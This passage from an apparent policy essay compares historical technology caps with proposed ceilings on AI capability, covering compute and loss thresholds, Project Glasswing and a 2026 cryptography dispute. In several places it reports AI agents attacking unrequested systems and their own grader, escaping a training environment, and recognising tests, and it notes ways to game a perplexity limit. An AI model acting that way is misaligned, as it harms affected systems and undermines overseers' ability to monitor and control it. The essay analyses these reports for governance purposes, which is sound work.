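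Vermeer's own example is even stronger. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. Researchers everywhere observed the pause without inspectors or a chokepoint. It probably helped that the group was small and the pause was temporary. But the example shows that a limit can hold without most of the conditions tested here if the people it applies to think it is sensible.

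### Caps and upgrades in sequence

In some cases, the cap came first and a defensive upgrade later replaced it. The Air Force degraded GPS until the military could block the signal in a war zone, and the scanner ban covered the years before digital phones. In others, the cap and the upgrade operated together. European trucks have both speed limiters and automatic brakes, and US police adopted laser guns while the radar detector ban stayed in force.

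In the third sequence, which is the one to avoid, the cap delayed the upgrade. Export limits, for example, delayed strong encryption even in products sold inside the United States. The scanner ban may have had a similar but milder effect, since the earlier plan to punish eavesdroppers had already given one phone company a reason to put off encryption.

A simple sum shows when a temporary cap helps. Suppose the upgrade takes *U* years, the cap delays the harm by *D* years, and the cap also slows the upgrade by *s* years, perhaps because it makes the problem seem less urgent. The number of years in which people face the harm without the upgrade is

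$$U + s - D$$

or zero if that is negative. If the upgrade takes five years and the cap delays the harm by three, people are exposed for two years instead of five. If the cap also slows the upgrade by three years, they are exposed for five years again, and everyone has borne the cost of the cap for nothing. A temporary cap is therefore useful only if *D* is larger than *s*.

Whether defenders use the time a cap gives them seems to depend on who is responsible for strengthening the defences. Local police had no power to stop a drone until after DJI removed its blocks. During the encryption dispute, Congress never took up the plan to help the FBI cope with encrypted evidence. Phone companies had little reason to hurry, because callers bore most of the harm from eavesdropping.

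GPS is the one case in which defenders clearly finished building a replacement for the cap. The Defense Department both wanted the cap and had to replace it by a deadline, which it beat by six years. The degraded signal gave American forces little protection in the meantime, so the deadline probably helped more than the cap did.

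## Thresholds and ceilings on AI capability

AI laws and company policies contain many thresholds, but nearly all are trigger thresholds. A developer that crosses one must test the model, report on it or protect it better, and may then build a more capable one. Ceilings became a serious proposal only in autumn 2026, when the heads of two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, called for limits on how fast or how far AI should advance.

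### What happens when a developer crosses a threshold

The laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes compute convenient for regulators.

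| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety policy | In force since January 2026 |
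| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Company safety policies | A dangerous capability, such as helping novices make a biological weapon | Add safeguards before release or further development | Set by each company |

None of these laws sets a maximum amount of compute. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but only case by case. New York legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was closer to a ceiling, but the amended law relies on disclosure and reporting, as California's does.

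Company policies measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. To test for one, a company might have novices simulate the key steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices this kind of help.

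Such a threshold becomes a ceiling if no available safeguard is good enough. Whether that ever happens depends on who judges the safeguards, and under a voluntary policy the company that wants to release the model judges them itself.

### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ after

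$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed this in December, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, repeated it the same day. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed the training took far more operations. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under California's law, regardless of its capabilities. Anthropic may still have duties because of a model above the threshold, but the law would not require a report when it releases one below it.

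Officials had to keep raising the performance limits on exported computers because ordinary machines kept exceeding them, whereas a compute threshold for AI may need to come down as dangerous models take less compute to train. Lowering a threshold is politically harder than raising one because it imposes duties on companies that had none.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried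 to hack into the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
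3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it, so he expected that even an extra year or two of research before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

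*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would combine risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One of his proposals, as Faisal describes it, is that a company should wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to build with the help of the one before. A 30-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days, which slows progress by about 14%. If AI assistance shortens the cycle to 60 days, the same wait stretches it to 90 and slows progress by a third. The wait therefore becomes a stricter limit as progress accelerates, whereas a fixed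 compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. This calculation assumes that researchers can do little useful work during the wait, which is doubtful because they could keep using the older model.

An obvious objection to the rules Amodei proposes is that his company would gain from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Large Canadian hauliers likewise asked for a rule requiring speed limiters, which most of them already used, and their support helped the rule last. Support from the leading companies is therefore a reason to expect that a limit on AI would last too. But a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leaders, so their support doesn't show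 that the limit is set at the right level.

### Perplexity and loss

OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling uses a measure called perplexity. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

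In this formula *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303, so the loss is their average, 1.12. The perplexity is e^1.12, or about 3.1. A model that always split its probability equally among three tokens, including the correct one, would have about the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

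OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models, which he calls log-perplexity, in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a passage of the essay quoted elsewhere. The conversions assume natural logarithms.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
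|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model that predicts text better can also compress it more, because a token takes fewer bits to record when the model gave it a higher probability. GPT-4's loss corresponds to about 1,310 bits per thousand tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1,100.

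### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better compression, so a measure of compression could serve as a shared yardstick. He does not know which abilities will appear at 0.68–0.70, but he expects that by then the main current methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will be better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until monitoring had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

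The limit could become relevant soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the recent rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach the 0.68–0.70 range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

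That forecast relies on the few models trained since February 2026, which OpenAI tested on a small set of text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly due to how the models were measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but agrees that it is possible.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They would base the position of the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI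 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where this threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls Altman and Brockman's plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The computer export limit, which officials raised 974-fold in ten years, is a good reason to take this criticism seriously. But a limit that changes only when safeguards improve is different from one that changes with the market, provided that someone other than the company judges the safeguards. Altman and Brockman have not yet proposed who would do this.

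There is some evidence that AI companies are serious about limiting capabilities. OpenAI reportedly stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Either company could reverse its decision on its own, as DJI did with its drone zones.

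### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the results for four OpenAI models.

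| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss fell by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. Loss fell 14 times as much from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but the index rose by only 10. A ceiling that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

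The history of the two measures supports Kaplan. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone watching only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

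The second drawback is that a company can change its measured loss without changing what its models can do, for example by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. The third is that a ceiling on loss would give companies a reason to build smaller pretrained models and improve them with heavier reinforcement learning. Nvidia responded to the chip rules in a similar way, cutting the abilities the rules counted and keeping the ones customers wanted. Kaplan thinks the shift to heavier reinforcement learning could be more dangerous. Because reinforcement learning rewards results, a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident even attacked their grader.

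Kaplan acknowledged that his evidence was preliminary and circumstantial. It is strong on his first point, since anyone can check the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 against OpenAI's figures. It is weaker on his third, because nobody has compared two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, to see which behaves worse.

Pachocki had named the gap after pretraining as a weakness of his proposal, and he wanted limits that used other measurements too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the limits should rely on loss.

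### Comparing companies, and cheating

Companies split text into tokens differently, which distorts any comparison of loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same thousand-word text equally well, with a total loss of 990. If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.76. If the other divides it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.55, and a capability ceiling set at a loss of 0.70 per token would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic first.

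A simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or words instead. The companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two published curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would score too well.

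Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to a letter that does occur. A subtler version would be harder to spot. If a model gives a probability of one in a trillion to a token that makes up 1% of the text, its loss rises by about

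$$0.01 \times \ln(10^{12}) \approx 0.28$$

A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.98, about the same as GPT-3.5. An auditor could catch this by reading the training code or by retraining the model briefly to recover the hidden performance. But some changes, such as a new way of splitting text, have innocent explanations, and in those cases the auditor would have to guess the company's motive.

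### Several measures, with evaluators inside the company

Kaplan would replace a single ceiling on loss with a set of measures. Developers would track a capability score for the finished model, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well the company oversees its own AI agents and how it divides its computing power between uses, neither of which outsiders can now see.

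Ho and colleagues explain how to build the capability score. They assume that each model *m* has a single level of capability *C* and each test *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is then an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model three units better scores 95%, and one six units better scores 99.8%, so the test barely separates those two. The researchers fitted about 40 tests of varying difficulty to about 200 models, so they could still compare a weak model with a strong one even if the two had never taken the same test. In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

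Someone has to check such numbers, and the models in question may never leave the company, so both of Amodei's essays and Kaplan's reply rely on embedded evaluators. Amodei likens them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would see training methods and internal models as well as finished products, and report on incidents and broken commitments. Ontario's roadside inspectors read one stored number and missed trucks whose owners had altered the settings behind it, which an inspector working at the haulier's garage would have been much more likely to catch.

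In an early example of outside evaluation, Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it would apply to nearly any good measure of progress, so the public would have to trust the evaluators, much as it trusts bank examiners. However, METR cannot impose penalties, whereas bank examiners work for a public authority that can.

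### How compute, loss and capability tests would work as limits

The past cases suggest asking whether the technology has few substitutes, changes slowly and can be controlled at a chokepoint, whether inspection is workable, and whether the limit uses a measure that tracks the harm and puts little burden on lawful users.

The main advantages of limiting compute are that its supply has chokepoints and its use can be inspected, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips from very few manufacturers and a large data centre is hard to hide. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and it becomes a worse one as efficiency improves sixfold each year. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would not have restricted most of that year's Claude models.

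One way to avoid part of this problem is to cap the computing power that a company devotes to improving AI, including experiments, rather than the computing power used in each training run. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers this because a ceiling on finished models leaves researchers free to keep discovering better methods, which accumulate unused. If the ceiling lasts a year and efficiency improves sixfold, a company that then breaks or leaves the agreement immediately gains the equivalent of six times the computing power. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and point out that limits on research compute create one too, since the company still has the chips and could switch them back. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the delay prevented.

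Loss follows capability more closely than compute does because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs. Researchers can also forecast a model's loss before training it, better than they can forecast any other measure of capability, so a company could know in advance that a planned run would cross the threshold. Under a cap on loss, companies could still raise capability, mainly through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They still favour a limit on loss as a first common standard that companies could extend later.

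Capability tests, like a truck's speed, are the measure closest to the harm itself, but they become less useful as models improve. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on a widely used test called MMLU, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

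All three kinds of limit share two weaknesses. A ceiling on American companies would not bind Chinese ones, whose best models have trailed by about seven months, so an American ceiling that lasted longer than that might end the United States' lead without preventing the capability from being developed. A ceiling on general capability would also harm lawful users more than in any of the seven cases, because it would hold back medical research and software repair along with everything else. The encryption limits were harmful and short-lived because they restricted lawful uses in the same way.

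Limits on AI capability have in their favour that they would bind very few companies, and several of those companies' leaders have asked for limits. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. The voluntary pause on DNA experiments in the 1970s also began among a small group who agreed on the danger.

### Where the comparison with past technologies breaks down

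In every earlier case, the harm came from a person who used or misused the equipment, so a government could deter or catch that person or jam the equipment. An AI agent can cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, and, unlike a truck fitted with a limiter, it may work against the measures meant to stop it. Defenders then have to guard against the product itself, and the developer's own staff are best placed to do so.

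A limit on AI also has to apply before the product exists. Regulators could test trucks, drones and chips before setting limits on them, but nobody knows exactly what an AI model can do until it has been trained, and a company can use it internally for months before selling it. The agent that led OpenAI to pause in September escaped during training, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late.

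This makes it harder to choose a measure. Compute and loss are available early but are weak predictors of what a model will do. Capability tests are more informative, but they can't be done until the model is running.

### The case for a ceiling

A trigger threshold makes sense only if there is something useful to require of the developer who crosses it. For cyberattacks there is, because software maintainers can find and repair flaws. Nobody has a proven defence against loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own course and people can't stop it. Companies can monitor what their models write and do, but Pachocki expects the current methods to deteriorate as models improve. If that happens, these defences will not catch up with the danger by themselves. If developers cannot yet make a much more capable system safe, a duty to test it and report on it documents the risk without reducing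 it.

The harm could also be permanent. Ontario could compare collisions in the three years before and after its rule, and the Air Force could have switched its GPS error back on, but people who lost control of a very capable AI system might have no chance to correct the mistake. That justifies accepting some delay for even a small reduction in risk. If a disaster would be 500 times as bad as a year's delay in AI's benefits, a one-year ceiling is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. The figure of 500 is only an illustration, and many people would put it far higher.

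The speed of AI development strengthens the case for a ceiling, because people need time to design and test safeguards, and AI that builds its own successors may not leave them enough. A ceiling also helps cautious companies, which otherwise lose ground whenever they stop to investigate a problem, as OpenAI says it did.

A delay reduces the risk if researchers use the time well and rivals observe the same limit. It may increase the risk if a less careful developer takes the lead, or if companies collect better training methods during the delay and then use them all at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself raises this last possibility. A ceiling therefore looks most useful if it covers reinforcement learning and research as well as pretraining, and binds every leading developer.

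A ceiling on AI capability also needs a condition for lifting it. The Defense Department stopped degrading civilian GPS after showing that it could jam the signal in a chosen area. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get equally strong evidence about AI, or will soon. Researchers can at least work towards Pachocki's milestone, a better way to monitor models, but they can test a monitoring method only on the models they have. To lift the ceiling, they would have to judge that the method will also work on a more capable model.

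## Giving defenders stronger AI first

The alternative to capping AI capability until safeguards are ready is to let it grow while making sure that defenders benefit earlier or more than attackers. AI companies already do this in cybersecurity by giving some of the people who repair software early access to their strongest models.

### Four versions of the idea

In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. Examples include air filters that remove viruses, wastewater tests that detect an outbreak early, and software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. In a follow-up in 2025, Buterin worried that very capable AI might arrive before such defences were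 ready. If legal liability for AI companies was not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose limits on who may have powerful AI and argue for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Their main reason is that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email asks for much the same thing as a marketing department, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. This forecast seems reasonable for hospitals and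 courts but less so for hacking, because an attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by when they act. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it once someone attempts it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, prosecuting people who sell hacking tools makes the attempt less likely, patched software keeps the intruder out, and paper records let doctors continue treating patients. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting capability becomes harder as more developers can afford to build it, and they see adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

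Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. Toner wants governments to use that time to prepare, since they probably cannot prevent the spread.

A rough calculation shows how long the buffer might last. If the computing power needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power can match today's leading model after

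$$t = \frac{\log k}{\log 6} \text{ years}$$

For a developer with a hundredth of the computing power, that is about 2.6 years. But attackers do not have to train a model themselves if a richer developer gives one away. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so their average lag of about seven months is a better guess at the buffer.

### Early access for people who repair software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic (2026) said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The partners could use it to search for flaws before attackers had anything similar.

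Some of them found many vulnerabilities. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of version 148.

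OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for vetted security workers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This would cap the model's abilities for most users while giving the testers stronger tools for defence.

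The companies expect the advantage to be brief. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. They called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

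### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

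These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, disputes part of VulnCheck's reading and points out that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Outsiders cannot see what Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products. The ledger also includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn. Even without these entries, 217 fixes in seven months is very few.

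Part of the problem is that someone has to check each report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

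A fix in the source code may not reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews a researcher who looks for "backport gaps", where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a released version. AI has made these gaps easy to find, and an attacker who finds one can read the fix to learn what the flaw is.

The earlier formula for zero-day flaws assumed that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. If only repaired flaws count, the result can change completely. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker finds five, and the defender uses a stronger model to find eight but repairs only two. The attacker can then expect

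$$5 \times \frac{10-2}{10} = 4$$

usable flaws. A defender who found only five but repaired them all would hold the attacker to 2.5. Beyond a certain point, money spent on maintainers therefore does more good than a better model for finding flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, attackers may already have had models as good as the one Anthropic reserved for defenders. Mozilla's results show a large improvement over an older Claude model but include no comparison with other companies' models.

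### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI can also help defenders rule out whole classes of flaws at once. In formal verification, an engineer states a property that a program should have and constructs a mathematical proof that the program always has it. A second program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification has taken too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), which took about 20 person-years to verify.

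In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to find and patch bugs, because nobody can prove that faulty code is safe. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

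The comparison with seL4 shows how much cheaper proofs have become, but Claude proved narrower properties than the seL4 team, which proved that the kernel's code does what its full specification requires. Claude's proofs for one library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design, show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

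That is a strong result for those programs, since ordinary testing could never cover every input. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. A proof about memory errors also would not reveal a login check that admits the wrong person. The proof applies only to the version of the code that Claude analysed, so developers have to update the proof when they change the program.

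Even so, proofs avoid much of the trouble with patching. A maintainer who adopts a verified library does not have to sort through reports of memory errors in the code the proof covers. In the zero-day formula, proofs reduce the total number of flaws, which helps the defender even if the attacker has an equally good model.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on RSA and elliptic curves, two methods that a large quantum computer could break. By 2026 engineers had begun to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. That year AI companies found that they might be able to weaken some existing encryption without a quantum computer.

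Anthropic published the first results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published further work on lattices, the mathematics behind many post-quantum methods. Outside experts judged that this work did not threaten current systems either.

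Other findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

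Accounts of what followed differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who say all three companies paused. One source says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. The New York Times had earlier reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request.

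The government made the matter public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency's guidance instructed them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

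The agencies did not say which methods were weak, so outsiders guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their theories. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers also use that word for weaknesses that fall far short of a practical attack. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

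Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in their own statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would keep their methods secret, and would strengthen safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They announced no pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

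They cited Shafi Goldwasser for that argument. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports keeping a discovery secret while engineers repair the systems it threatens, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that rivals could make the same discoveries because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on this.

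According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering broader rules that might require AI industry researchers to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography and might give the agency a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same work.

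### Which measures restrict and which defend

The dispute is easier to judge if each measure is taken separately.

| Measure | Status | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing AI-driven code-breaking research | Reported by anonymous sources | Cap |
| Stopping models from helping customers attack common encryption | Under way | Cap |
| Requiring security clearances | Under consideration | Limit on who may do the research |
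| Keeping attack methods secret | Under way | Limit on information |
| Giving the NSA a first look | Under consideration | Helps defenders only if the NSA passes on what they need |
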